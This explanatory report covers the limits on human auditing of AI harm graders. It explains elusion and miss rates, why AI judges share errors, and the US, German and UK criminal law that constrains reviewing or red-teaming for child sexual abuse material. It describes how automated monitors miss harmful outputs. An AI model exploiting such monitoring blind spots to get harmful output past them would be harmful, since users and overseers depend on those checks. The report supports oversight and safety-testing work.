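# Legal and wellbeing constraints on human review of potentially harmful AI model outputs

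## Why people must read what a harm grader has passed

AI developers test whether their models produce harmful material, such as instructions for a weapon, encouragement to self-harm or sexual images of children. A widely used model produces far more than people can read, so developers leave most of the judging to a grader (also called a harm classifier), which is an automated classifier or a second AI model that labels each output harmful or harmless. Graders make mistakes, and the direct way to find harmful outputs that a grader has missed is to have people read some of the outputs it labeled harmless. For some material, however, that reading is a crime, requires an expert whom few developers can call on, or harms the reader. These constraints limit what anyone can know about how often a grader fails.

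### How a test counts failures

Some graders work as filters in a live service. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes small AI systems that check for restricted biology requests and harmful outputs. When one flags something, the user's request goes to a less capable model. Other graders score models in tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "safe completion rate", the share of test cases in which the model did nothing that OpenAI's policies disallow. Anthropic reports "harmless response rates" for its Claude Opus 5. Testers who deliberately attack a model usually report the opposite figure, an attack success rate. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), from the UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom, defines this as the proportion of prompts that yield the specified harm.

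When a grader does the scoring, all these figures are calculated the same way. The model answers, say, 10,000 prompts, the grader labels each answer, and a program divides the number of harmful labels by 10,000. A miss, meaning a harmful output that the grader passed, is counted as harmless, so more misses make the model look safer.

Harmless outputs that a grader wrongly flags are easier to catch than harmful ones it wrongly passes, because staff often review flagged outputs but nobody has a reason to look at passed ones. The grader's confidence may not help identify its mistakes either. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026), one person relabeled 150 model responses without seeing the AI judge's labels. The judge had reported high confidence in all 150 of its labels, including those the person disagreed with.

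### Elusion rate and miss rate

Every output has a label from the grader and a true status, which gives four combinations. The table shows them for an invented batch of 100,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader says harmful** | 600 (caught) | 900 (false alarms) | 1,500 |
| **Grader says harmless (passed)** | 400 (misses) | 98,100 (correctly passed) | 98,500 |
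| **Total** | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The elusion rate is the share of passed outputs that are harmful, here 400 out of 98,500, or 0.4%. The miss rate is the share of all harmful outputs that the grader passed, here the same 400 out of 1,000, or 40%. A developer could therefore truthfully say that 99.6% of the outputs its grader passes are harmless, even though the grader passes 40% of the harmful ones. The two rates differ so much because harmful outputs are rare, and the rarer they are, the weaker a low elusion rate is as evidence that the grader catches them.

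The term "elusion" comes from lawsuits, where lawyers use software to search millions of emails for relevant ones and then check what the search left behind. The elusion rate is the share of those leftover emails that are relevant. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) shows how a low rate can mislead, using the example of a search that finds nothing. If 1% of the collection is relevant, that search has an elusion rate of only 1% even though it missed 100% of the relevant emails.

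A similar problem arose in a US patent case, *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*. According to FindLaw's copy of a July 2023 order, one side had produced 54 documents and then read a random sample of 2,397 that its search terms had left out. Two were relevant, an elusion rate of 0.08%. At that rate, the full set of 662,502 excluded documents would contain about 530 relevant ones, roughly ten times as many as the side had produced. One extra search term then found 28 relevant documents, none of which had been in the sample. The court's special master concluded that the low rate might be "misleading" and ordered further review.

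AI researchers sometimes divide the number of missed outputs by the total number checked, which gives neither the elusion rate nor the miss rate. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on a safety method for models that take audio input, compared an AI judge with human annotators on 500 responses. The annotators found 186 responses unsafe, including three of the 274 that the judge had passed. The elusion rate is therefore 3 out of 274, or 1.1%, and the miss rate is 3 out of 186, or 1.6%, but the paper gives its false negative rate as 3 out of 500, or 0.6%.

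The choice matters more when misses are common. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports that its judge missed 26 violations among 270 responses, and calls this a false negative rate of 9.6%, or one violation in ten. The paper's other figures imply that the judge missed about 13% of the violations, and that more than a quarter of the responses it passed were violations. The paper rightly treats its counts of model failures as lower bounds.

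### The audit

An auditor can estimate the elusion rate directly by drawing a random sample of the outputs that the grader passed in some period, having people read it, and dividing the number of harmful outputs they find by the number they read. The sample has to be random because one picked by hand or by keyword represents only the outputs that someone thought to look for. Multiplying the elusion rate by the number of passed outputs gives an estimate of the total number of harmful outputs the grader missed.

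Grossman and Cormack add that reviewers should not know which label each item carries. Reviewers who know that everything in front of them has already passed will tend to agree with the grader. The remedy is to mix in a sample of flagged items. This sample also shows how many harmful outputs the grader caught, which the auditor needs to calculate the miss rate.

Reviewers often find no misses in their sample, but the elusion rate may still be above zero. By the rule of three, if reviewers read *n* randomly drawn outputs and find no misses, the elusion rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who report operations without complications, and restricted it to samples larger than 30. For an audit of 3,000 passed outputs, the limit is 0.1%. If the true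 rate were 0.1%, an audit of that size would find no misses only about one time in twenty. Even after such an audit, a grader that passes ten million outputs a day could be letting through as many as 10,000 harmful ones.

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) ran an audit of this kind in *Beyond Simulations*, a study of the mental-health chatbot Ash. Some of the team work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI. An AI judge flagged conversations in which users showed signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm. It graded the user's risk rather than the harmfulness of the chatbot's replies, but the same method can be used to audit a harm grader. Clinicians who could not see the judge's labels read 600 conversations drawn at random from 20,000. They found no sign of suicide risk or self-harm in the 589 that the judge had passed. By the rule of three, the elusion rate (the share of passed conversations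 that should have been flagged) is below about 0.5%.

The same 600 readings are much weaker evidence about the miss rate, because only six of the conversations were at-risk. The judge flagged all six, but with so few cases the study's 95% confidence interval for the share caught runs from 54% to 100%. The judge could be missing nearly half of all at-risk conversations and still have produced this result.

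### Why the reference label is a human one

To tell whether a grader missed something, an auditor needs a reference label, often called a gold label, to compare with the grader's label. The reference must come from another source, since any grader scores perfectly against its own answers. Developers write policies about what counts as harmful, but no instrument measures harm, and whether an output breaks a policy depends on what a person could do with it or how it would affect them. The best available reference is therefore the judgment of an informed person. Human reviewers also make errors and disagree, and an audit has to allow for that. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), asks developers to state whether they compared an automated grader with human graders or other automated ones, and, where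 people did the grading, how much they agreed.

A second AI model may overlook the same harmful outputs as the harm grader, and their agreement would then wrongly suggest that those outputs are safe. People therefore need to read what the grader has passed, even though a second model would be cheaper and would not be limited by fatigue, trauma or the law.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, put numbers on this for the simplest case, two models that judge whether a claim is true. Suppose one wrongly accepts a share *p*₁ of false claims, the other a share *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*. The share of false claims that both accept is then

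*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If one model wrongly accepts 10% of false claims, a better one accepts 5%, and their errors are uncorrelated, then both accept 0.5% of false claims, and the weaker model exposes nine out of ten of the better one's errors by disagreeing. If the weaker model repeats every error the better one makes, both accept 5% of false claims, and the second check exposes none of the better model's errors. An auditor who has only the two models' labels cannot tell where between these extremes a pair of graders lies.

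Choosing models from different developers may make their errors only slightly less alike. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, reading their judgments from internal activations as well as from their text. With one method of reading the activations, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. In the example above, that would reduce shared errors from 2.9% to 2.2%, still more than four times the figure for independent models. The benefit in the experiment itself was smaller and inconsistent. Pairs from different families jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% or 8.4% for pairs from the same family, depending on the method.

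Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine leading models from seven families, judging how pairs of sentences relate, provided about as much information as two independent voters, and that the best single judge matched or beat the whole panel. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge also made mistakes on the same cases. The problem may get worse, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

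None of these four studies had models label harmful outputs, so how much harm graders' errors overlap is an open question. But errors overlap on enough different tasks that assuming independence would be reckless. A second model can still find some misses cheaply, but people have to establish how many it leaves behind. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) accordingly recommends calibrating AI judges against ground-truth data, separately for each pairing of judge and model.

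### Three limits and three settings

Three things make it difficult for people to review these outputs. Many countries make it a crime to possess child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and some of these laws also cover AI-generated images, so a reviewer who opens or stores such an output may commit a crime. Few people can tell whether an answer about a pathogen or a nerve agent would help someone build a weapon, and some of those who can need a government security clearance for the work. Reading violent or abusive material can also cause psychological harm, which limits how much an employer can reasonably ask anyone to read.

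How much each limit restricts a review depends on the review's purpose. In an audit of real use, reviewers read a random sample of a model's outputs to its users. Ofcom calls a simple version of this a spot check. Most of the sample is harmless, so reviewers see little disturbing material, but they see it without warning. A reviewer may open an illegal image or come across a chemistry answer that only a specialist could judge. The auditor cannot simply remove such items beforehand, because the grader under test is the tool that would sort them, and the most important items are those it has mislabeled.

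The developer chooses the prompts in a pre-release test set, so it knows roughly what each answer will be about. It can send the biology answers to biologists and divide the distressing topics among several readers. It can also leave out child sexual abuse altogether, which keeps its staff within the law but means it has no measurement on that subject. Test sets contain far more harmful material than ordinary use does, and their error rates, including the elusion rate, do not carry over to real users. OpenAI built its main set around cases that earlier models handled badly and warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic.

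Red teaming means trying to make a model produce harmful output in order to find its weaknesses. Testers create the material, so they face more legal risk than someone who only reads it. Ofcom pointed out in 2024 that UK law made it an offence to make CSAM, or to attempt to, as well as to possess it, so a tester risked prosecution even when the model refused. Experts have to devise the attacks as well as read the answers, and their exposure is the heaviest because their job is to produce the worst possible output. Red teams rely on graders too. In Ofcom's worked example, a fictional social media company sends a chatbot 10,000 prompts about eating disorders and uses text and image classifiers to count the harmful replies. Any harmful reply the classifiers miss lowers the measured attack success rate and stays hidden until a person reads it.

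## How US and German criminal law restricts reviewing child sexual abuse material

US federal law makes it a crime to possess images of child sexual abuse, with no exception for people who test AI systems. Suppose a company runs a public image generator and stores the pictures its users make. To find out what its grader misses, it draws a random sample of 3,000 images that the grader passed, and an employee opens them one by one. One shows a child being abused. The legal consequences depend on the kind of image, who made it, who opened it, and what that person does with it.

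### Which images are illegal

Federal statutes still use the older term "child pornography". The U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*, section 2256 of title 18, limits the term to visual depictions of sexually explicit conduct by someone under 18. It covers three kinds of image:

- an image made by using a real minor
- a digital or computer-generated image that is "indistinguishable from" one of a real minor
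- an image altered so that a recognizable real child appears to take part.

Photorealistic AI images fall under the second kind if an ordinary viewer would conclude that the child is real. Drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings do not count as indistinguishable, however explicit they are.

Section 1466A closes much of that gap by covering obscene images of minors, including drawings and computer-generated pictures, even if the minor does not exist. Courts decide what is obscene with a three-part test from a 1973 Supreme Court case (Pfefferkorn, *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, 2024). The work as a whole must appeal to a prurient interest in sex, show or describe sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Prosecutors seldom use this section. In December 2023, Pfefferkorn found 138 court decisions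 that cited it, against 7,475 that cited section 2252A, the main law on possessing and receiving child pornography.

Some AI images may be constitutionally protected speech. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that merely appeared to show minors, because making them harmed no child. The next year, Congress replaced "appears to be" with "indistinguishable from", and as of early 2024 no court had ruled on whether the new wording is constitutional. Pfefferkorn concludes that an AI image is probably protected if it is not obscene, does not depict an identifiable child, and was made by a model that was not trained on photographs of real abuse.

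A reviewer cannot tell from an image what data the model was trained on, and only a court can settle whether the image is obscene. Section 2252A gives defendants a defense if no actual minor was used to make the image, but they can raise it only after being charged, and it does not apply to altered images of identifiable children. A company that wants to protect its staff from prosecution therefore has to treat any realistic sexual image of a minor as illegal.

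### Opening, keeping and making an image

The table lists the offenses that matter most for reviewers and testers, with the prison terms for a first conviction. The first three are in section 2252A of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, the next two in section 1466A, and the last in section 2251.

| Conduct | Prison term | Defense for fewer than three images? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowingly receiving or distributing child pornography | 5 to 20 years | No |
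| Knowingly possessing it, or accessing it with intent to view | Up to 10 years, or 20 if the child is under 12 or prepubescent | Yes |
| Making an altered image of an identifiable child, with intent to distribute it | Up to 15 years | No |
| Making, receiving or distributing an obscene image of a minor, real or not | 5 to 20 years | No |
| Possessing such an obscene image | Same as for possessing child pornography | Yes |
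| Using a real minor to make sexually explicit images | 15 to 30 years | No |

The word "knowingly" protects the company and its employee at first. The image may have sat on the company's servers for weeks without anyone there knowing what it was, and the employee who opened it expected an ordinary picture. That changes once the employee has seen it, because anyone who then keeps the file does so knowingly.

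Pfefferkorn describes knowingly possessing, receiving or distributing photographs of real abuse as close to a strict liability offense, meaning that the reason for doing it hardly matters. A company also cannot avoid the problem by letting reviewers look at images on a remote screen without saving them, because Congress added "accesses with intent to view" to the possession offense in 2008.

A planned audit also weakens the claim of ignorance. If the company's own statistics predict a few illegal images in the sample, a prosecutor could argue that its reviewers deliberately sought them. The wording of the statute leaves open whether predicting that a few of 3,000 images are illegal amounts to knowing that any particular one is.

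### The defense for fewer than three images

A person charged with possessing child pornography has a defense if they had fewer than three images and, promptly and in good faith, either took reasonable steps to destroy each image or reported the matter to a law enforcement agency and gave it access to the images. They must not have kept any image or let anyone other than law enforcement see it.

An audit can easily go over the limit. Suppose the grader's true elusion rate is 0.1% and, for simplicity, that every miss is an illegal image. A sample of 3,000 passed images would then contain three on average. The number in any particular sample follows a Poisson distribution almost exactly, so the chance of finding *k* illegal images is

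*e*⁻³ × 3ᵏ / *k*!

This gives a 5% chance of finding none, 15% of finding one, 22% of finding two, and 58% of finding three or more and losing the defense. Dividing the sample equally among three reviewers reduces each reviewer's chance of losing the defense to about 8%, but the company still holds every image.

Even a company that finds only one or two images cannot treat the defense as permission to test. The defense covers only possession and access, so a reviewer who is sent the files might instead be charged with receiving them, which carries a minimum sentence of five years and has no such defense. Like the defense for images made without a real minor, it helps only after someone has been charged. Good faith is also harder to believe of a company that draws a new sample every month than of someone who came across one image by accident.

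The conditions also conflict with how an audit works. Auditors normally want a second person to check difficult labels, but showing the image to a colleague forfeits the defense, so one person's brief look has to serve as the reference label. If that person destroys the image, nobody can later check whether the grader or the reviewer was wrong, and the missing item can distort the audit's estimate.

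### Reporting the image and preserving it

A company that offers an online service must report the image, not just destroy it. Section 2258A of the U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, requires a provider with "actual knowledge" of an apparent child pornography offense to report it as soon as reasonably possible to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit, runs the CyberTipline and passes reports on to the police. A provider that knowingly and willfully fails to report faces a first fine of up to $850,000 if it has at least 100 million monthly users, and up to $600,000 if it has fewer. For later failures, the maximum fines rise to $1 million and $850,000 respectively.

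However, the same section does not require providers to monitor their users or search for illegal material. A company that never reads what its grader passes will seldom learn of a miss or have anything to report. Auditing the grader creates a duty to report each time a reviewer finds an image, so the more careful company takes on more legal work and risk.

The duty to report covers apparent violations of section 2252A but not of section 1466A, so an obscene cartoon can be illegal to possess even though platforms don't have to report it. Pfefferkorn found that platforms often report such images anyway, because failing to report an illegal image could have serious consequences for them, while reporting a lawful one has few. NCMEC's reporting system has a label for anime, drawings and other virtual images.

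After filing its report, the company must preserve the contents for a year. The period was 90 days until 2024, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. Congress lengthened it in the *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (REPORT Act, 2024) to give investigators more time, and also allowed companies to keep the material longer to combat child exploitation.

The auditor can do little with the preserved copy. The company must store it securely and limit staff access to what preservation requires, which probably does not cover running an improved grader on it or asking a second reviewer for an opinion. The company may disclose the image only to law enforcement, to NCMEC or in response to legal process such as a court order, so it cannot send the image to an outside laboratory. The police cannot return it for testing either, because nothing in the section authorizes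 them to give such images to a provider.

A company can still keep a hash, a digital fingerprint calculated from the file. If someone uploads the same picture again, software can recognize it without anyone looking at it. But an image generator makes new pictures, and the company cannot use hashes of old ones to test whether the grader would catch them.

### Who counts as a provider

The duty to report and the legal protection that comes with it apply only to providers. Section 2258E of the U.S. Code (*Definitions*) defines a provider as an electronic communication service provider or a remote computing service. Section 2711 (*Definitions for chapter*), which covers stored communications, defines remote computing as offering computer storage or processing to the public over a communications network.

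Neither definition mentions AI, but a hosted chatbot or image generator seems to fit because it processes what members of the public send it and often stores the results. OpenAI already reports to NCMEC. The fit is less clear for a laboratory testing an unreleased model, since it is not yet serving the public. A university group that downloads a model to study it, or an auditing firm that only inspects other companies' systems, is probably not a provider.

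Section 2258B of the U.S. Code, *Limited Liability for the Reporting, Storage, and Handling of Certain Visual Depictions*, bars civil claims and criminal charges against a provider, or its directors, officers, employees or agents, for carrying out its duties to report and preserve. The immunity does not cover intentional misconduct, malice, reckless disregard of a risk of physical injury, or acts done for an unrelated purpose.

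An employee who reports the image from the sample is therefore well protected for making the report. The immunity less clearly covers the audit that uncovered the image. The company could argue that reading the sample was part of finding and reporting illegal material. A prosecutor could reply that the law did not require the company to search, so the search was not one of its duties.

An outside auditor is in a weaker position. A contractor working under the company's direction might count as its agent, but an auditor who must be independent of the company, so that regulators or the public will trust the result, has a harder time claiming to act on its behalf. In 2024 Congress extended immunity to vendors that NCMEC hires to support its work, provided they are not negligent. It also required those vendors to undergo an annual independent audit, limited to their cybersecurity. No comparable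 immunity protects someone who reads AI outputs to measure a grader's mistakes.

Section 2258B also requires a provider to minimize the number of employees with access to images it has reported. This spares people from seeing the material and protects the children in it, but it is another obstacle to a sound audit, which uses several reviewers to measure how often they disagree.

### When testers make the images

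The image in the sample came from a user, and the company discovered it only by reviewing the sample. Red-team testers generate such images themselves, so they can hardly claim to have found them by accident.

Section 2251, the most serious offense, probably does not apply because it requires the use of a real minor. But making an obscene image of an imaginary child is a crime under section 1466A, with a minimum sentence of five years. A tester who receives or keeps a photorealistic image may also violate section 2252A. Sections 1466A and 2252A both cover attempts, so a tester might be at risk even if the model refuses, as under the UK law that Ofcom described.

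Testers may check whether a model will "undress" a photograph of a real child. Pfefferkorn reads section 2252A as banning the production of such altered images only when someone intends to distribute them, and as not covering simple possession. But the statutory definition of child pornography includes altered images of identifiable children, and the possession offense applies to child pornography in general, so a testing team would be unwise to rely on this reading of the possession offense.

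A provider must report facts that point to an apparent offense regardless of who made the image, even if its own employee typed the prompt. The Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies that works on child safety, tells companies in *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) that they must report illegal content from red teaming or model training to NCMEC or the relevant authority.

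Such a report could easily mislead the police into looking for an offender and a victim. The Tech Coalition has therefore created a standard template for reporting AI-generated material, including images from red-team tests. For those images, the template includes an explanation that they came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim. This saves investigators time, but an industry form cannot give a tester immunity from prosecution.

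### Text is different from images

All the offenses in the table concern visual depictions. Reading a chatbot's sexual story about a child, or its advice on how to gain a child's trust, is therefore probably not a crime under these sections, even if the text is vile and breaks the company's rules. General obscenity law can apply to words, since the Supreme Court's test covers works that describe sexual conduct as well as those that show it. Even so, auditing text carries far less legal risk than auditing visual material.

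OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) reports that some users upload abuse images to ChatGPT and ask it to describe them, or include them in sexual role-play. A reviewer who opens the whole conversation to judge a written reply could therefore find an illegal image in the user's message. An auditor can reduce this risk by removing all uploaded files before anyone reads the text, though some replies will be harder to judge without them.

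If a chatbot writes code that draws a picture, the code itself might count as a visual depiction even though it looks like text, because the definition includes stored data that a computer can convert into an image. The image would usually be a drawing, which could still be illegal under section 1466A if it was obscene.

A company that makes only a chatbot can therefore lawfully do much more of this work than one that makes an image generator. For products that generate both text and images, a low elusion rate for text is weak evidence about images, where reviewers have been able to check far less.

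### What companies do in practice

In a 2025 statement, OpenAI wrote that it is illegal to red team AI models with CSAM, "even simulated", and that this makes it harder to test its safeguards thoroughly. This position is stricter than Pfefferkorn's analysis, in which some wholly artificial images are protected speech. But a tester cannot know in advance whether an image will be protected, so a cautious company may well follow OpenAI's rule. OpenAI also had a reason to stress the difficulty, since it used the same statement to support a New York bill that would protect companies doing this kind of work.

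OpenAI also compares uploads with hashes of known illegal images and uses a classifier from Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection technology, to look for new ones. It uses its own models to look for abuse too. It says that its human experts review material only when a classifier flags it. If so, they never see what the classifiers pass and cannot estimate the elusion rate, which is the share of passed material that is abusive.

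The problem extends beyond OpenAI. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, based on interviews with 52 people, found that legal risk was hindering red teaming at mainstream AI developers. The interviews took place between mid-2024 and early 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Only some of the 52 would have known how AI companies test their models, since the group included teachers, police officers, legislators and victims as well as platform staff. The finding shows that people in the industry see legal risk as a real obstacle, but not how many companies have cancelled or narrowed a test because of it.

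David Rust-Smith, a machine learning engineer at Thorn, told Mithani (2025) for *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that when one of Thorn's models performs worse than expected, his team cannot just look at the images it got wrong. The team has to wait for feedback from partners authorized to store and review the material. Engineers usually improve a classifier by studying its errors, changing something and testing again, so each wait slows the cycle. Rust-Smith added that Thorn would do more red teaming itself if it were clearer which parts were legally risky.

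By July 2026 the Tech Coalition was describing these limits as an ordinary part of the work. It advises companies to test lawful content and behavior where they cannot test illegal content directly, and considers this worthwhile even though the legal constraints "limit what testing can reveal". It also tells companies to decide in advance how to handle illegal images, because tests may produce them unintentionally.

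Some companies say they do test in this area. A spokesperson for Anthropic told Mithani that in-house experts red team its models for child sexual exploitation material. Meta, Microsoft and Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, committed in 2024 to safety principles from Thorn that include red teaming. Anthropic's statement and OpenAI's can both be true, because "exploitation material" is a broader category than illegal images. A team could test whether a chatbot writes abusive stories or helps someone groom a child without producing any images. Anthropic did not describe its methods, so outsiders cannot tell whether its tests go further.

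These accounts include no example of a tester being prosecuted, but the possibility of a charge holds companies back. Riana Pfefferkorn, who studies this area of law at Stanford, told Mithani that testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while the people they are trying to stop face no such restraint. A few states have addressed the problem, and Arkansas has an exception for adversarial testing, but a state exception does not protect testers from federal charges.

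### Germany

German law also makes it a crime to create, possess or distribute child sexual abuse material, but the risk for AI developers seems different there. In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) asked who would be liable if a user deliberately made such images with an AI model. Two public prosecutors and two legal scholars separately analyzed scenarios designed by two computer scientists, then met to settle their disagreements. The scenarios differed in details such as whether the user downloaded the model or used it online, how well the developer moderated it, and whether the developer stored the images.

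In their analysis, the user is the main offender, and the person responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding and abetting. German criminal law applies only to individuals, so a company's legal representative is at risk, not the company. The prosecution must prove intent, not just carelessness, but knowingly accepting a risk can count as intent.

This gives developers a reason to test. If a developer uses state-of-the-art moderation and reduces the risk to a tolerable level, a charge of aiding and abetting becomes unlikely. If moderation is weak or absent, a court may conclude that the developer knowingly accepted the risk. A ban in the terms of use does not protect the developer and may count against it, because it shows that the developer saw the danger. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues therefore recommend red teaming, clean training data, monitoring after release and regular updates. One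 round of testing before release is not enough for a model that people use online, because the safeguards have to be up to date each time a user makes a request.

As in the United States, a German provider is not criminally liable for illegal images on its servers until it actually knows about them. It must then block or remove them without delay. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also found that a user in Germany who makes a non-realistic, artistic image and does not intend to spread it commits no offense. In the United States, an obscene drawing can be illegal even if its owner never shows it to anyone.

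These rules can also affect companies outside Germany. German prosecutors can pursue some offenses against internationally protected interests, including offenses involving child sexual abuse material, even if they took place abroad and involved no Germans.

The recommendation to red team does not make every test lawful. The scenarios concern images made by users, with the developer as a possible accomplice. A tester who deliberately prompts a model for an illegal image is in the user's position and could be the main offender. A thorough testing program may therefore strengthen a German developer's defense while creating a new risk for the employee who runs the tests.

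## Legal permission to test models for child sexual abuse material

Lawmakers can remove the risk to testers by exempting them from the offenses. In 2026 the UK Parliament passed a law that lets ministers make such exemptions, but as of early December 2026 they appear not to have made any. In the United States, the main proposals are for a safe harbor, which would shield good-faith testers from prosecution or lawsuits.

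### The UK's technology testing defense

Lord Hanson of Flint, a Home Office minister, told the House of Lords that UK testers still faced the risk of prosecution that Ofcom had described in 2024 (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), this meant developers could not tell when their safeguards failed or check whether a fix had worked.

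Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* address this problem. They do not exempt anyone directly. They set up a procedure with four steps:

1. A minister drafts regulations that create a defense for authorized testers. The minister must consult the Scottish and Northern Irish governments about any part that falls within their legislatures' powers.
2. Both houses of Parliament approve the draft.
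3. The minister authorizes particular testers. Parliament has no vote on these decisions.
4. An authorized tester who faces a charge for one of the listed offenses can rely on the defense.

The Act gives these powers to "the Secretary of State", a title that several senior ministers hold. In *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the UK government said it expected the technology secretary and the home secretary to authorize AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which works to get abuse images removed from the internet. According to the memorandum, civil servants could also be testers. The Act does not restrict authorization to these groups, so a minister could also approve a university or an independent auditor.

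The defense can cover any activity that is part of, or connected with, testing a technology for either of two purposes. One is to investigate whether someone made or adapted the technology to create prohibited material, as with a tool that offenders share among themselves. The other is to test whether people could use it to create such material, which is the relevant purpose for an ordinary image generator.

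"Prohibited material" means anything that can give rise to an offense listed in section 112. For England and Wales, the list includes making, sharing and possessing indecent photographs of children, and possessing other prohibited images of children. It also includes offenses involving extreme pornography and intimate images of adults. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own lists. Ministers can change all three lists by regulations, with Parliament's approval. They may need to add to the list for England and Wales, because it omits the offense, created by the same Act, of possessing or publishing pornographic images of sexual activity with a child under 16.

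Some of the listed offenses can apply to text. The UK bans possession of a "paedophile manual", meaning any item containing advice on sexually abusing children, and a stored chatbot reply might qualify. A company that audits only text therefore has more reason to want permission in the UK than in the United States, where the main offenses concern images. In a letter to another peer, Hanson wrote that the government had widened an earlier version of the power to also cover tests of whether a model gives advice on grooming.

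### Conditions on testers, and the law's status

The regulations may attach conditions to an authorization or let the minister set them for each tester. They may also let the minister change, suspend or withdraw an authorization, and charge fees to recover the cost of running the scheme. The government promised to bring together experts in AI and child safety to help design safeguards to protect sensitive data, prevent leaks of illegal images and support researchers' wellbeing.

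Breaking a condition could become a crime, punishable by a fine. The Home Office wanted this option in case an authorized tester seriously disregarded the safety rules. The Act leaves open whether such a tester would also lose the defense and so face prosecution for the images themselves. A company would need to know this before asking its staff to test models.

Sections 111 and 112 came into force on June 29, 2026, but this only gave ministers the power to make regulations. Until ministers make those regulations and authorize someone, nobody can use the new defense, so a British developer who creates an illegal image in a test is in the same legal position as before the Act.

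The Act also creates an offense of making, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted to generate child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. This offense was not yet in force when the Act became law. It has its own defenses, including one for people acting to prevent, detect or investigate crime. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on the law, describes the testing defense as another way to let suitable organizations hold these tools. It also offers assurance that the offense targets people who optimize models for abuse and will not criminalize AI developers in general.

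### Proposals in the United States

Pfefferkorn, a Stanford legal researcher, wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbor for technology companies that red team their models for CSAM. She told Mithani that the bill should be as concise as the REPORT Act, the 2024 law that lengthened the period for preserving reported images. That law passed the Senate by unanimous consent and the House by voice vote, so Congress can agree on small technical changes in this area.

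Pfefferkorn made the case again in the New York Times in January 2026, after xAI's chatbot Grok had produced sexualized images of people without their consent. According to Stanford HAI, she called for immediate congressional hearings on a safe harbor. Testers still had no federal protection at that point.

The Justice Department could act without Congress by publishing a "comfort letter", a statement that it will not prosecute a particular kind of testing. In 2022, it adopted a similar policy against charging "good-faith security research" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Before that, people who looked for security flaws to report them risked being treated as criminals. In Newser's summary of the New York Times article, Pfefferkorn points out that the department changed its policy only after major hacks by Russian adversaries, and warns against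 a similar delay over AI.

AI testers resemble security researchers in that both do what an offender does, but to prevent harm. However, a successful CSAM test produces an illegal image, whereas a security researcher can report a flaw without keeping anything illegal. A comfort letter for AI testers would therefore have to cover what happens to the images afterwards, including who may see them and when the company must destroy them.

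A letter would also be less secure than a law, because the offenses would remain in law and a later administration could withdraw the letter. Pfefferkorn sees the same weakness in an executive order. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive orders on AI within days of taking office. One of those orders had led to a report that called for more research on red teaming for CSAM and noted the legal barriers to it. The department could instead make private agreements with individual companies, but Pfefferkorn argues this would not work on a large scale.

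States have their own laws against CSAM, and a Justice Department letter would not bind state prosecutors. A company operating in many states would therefore need either an exception like Arkansas's in each one or a federal law that overrides state offenses.

In 2026, OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* called on states to "enable a good-faith CSAM prevention safe harbor", to make sure their laws cover AI-generated images, and to clarify when an attempt is a crime. The last two changes could make the safe harbor more necessary. If a state clarified that typing a prompt counts as an attempt even when the model refuses, every red-team prompt for an illegal image could be an offense unless the tester had an exemption.

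### Objections to exempting testers

An exemption might help offenders who pretend to be testers. To prevent this, Pfefferkorn proposes limiting immunity to a particular company's employees and contractors. Someone caught with illegal images could then not gain immunity just by claiming to be a researcher. The limit would also exclude academics and independent auditors, unless they signed a contract with the company whose model they wanted to examine.

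The UK system handles this risk better, because a minister decides in advance who may test and can withdraw permission later. It can include independent organizations without opening the defense to everyone. However, nobody can start until the government has processed an application, and small organizations may struggle to pay the fees. Under either system, an offender could be among a company's own staff, so testers would need supervision.

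*Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a Pixel Envy blog post that largely agrees with Pfefferkorn, criticizes AI companies for often outsourcing what they call red teaming to workers in developing countries. An American safe harbor would not protect those workers from prosecution in their own countries.

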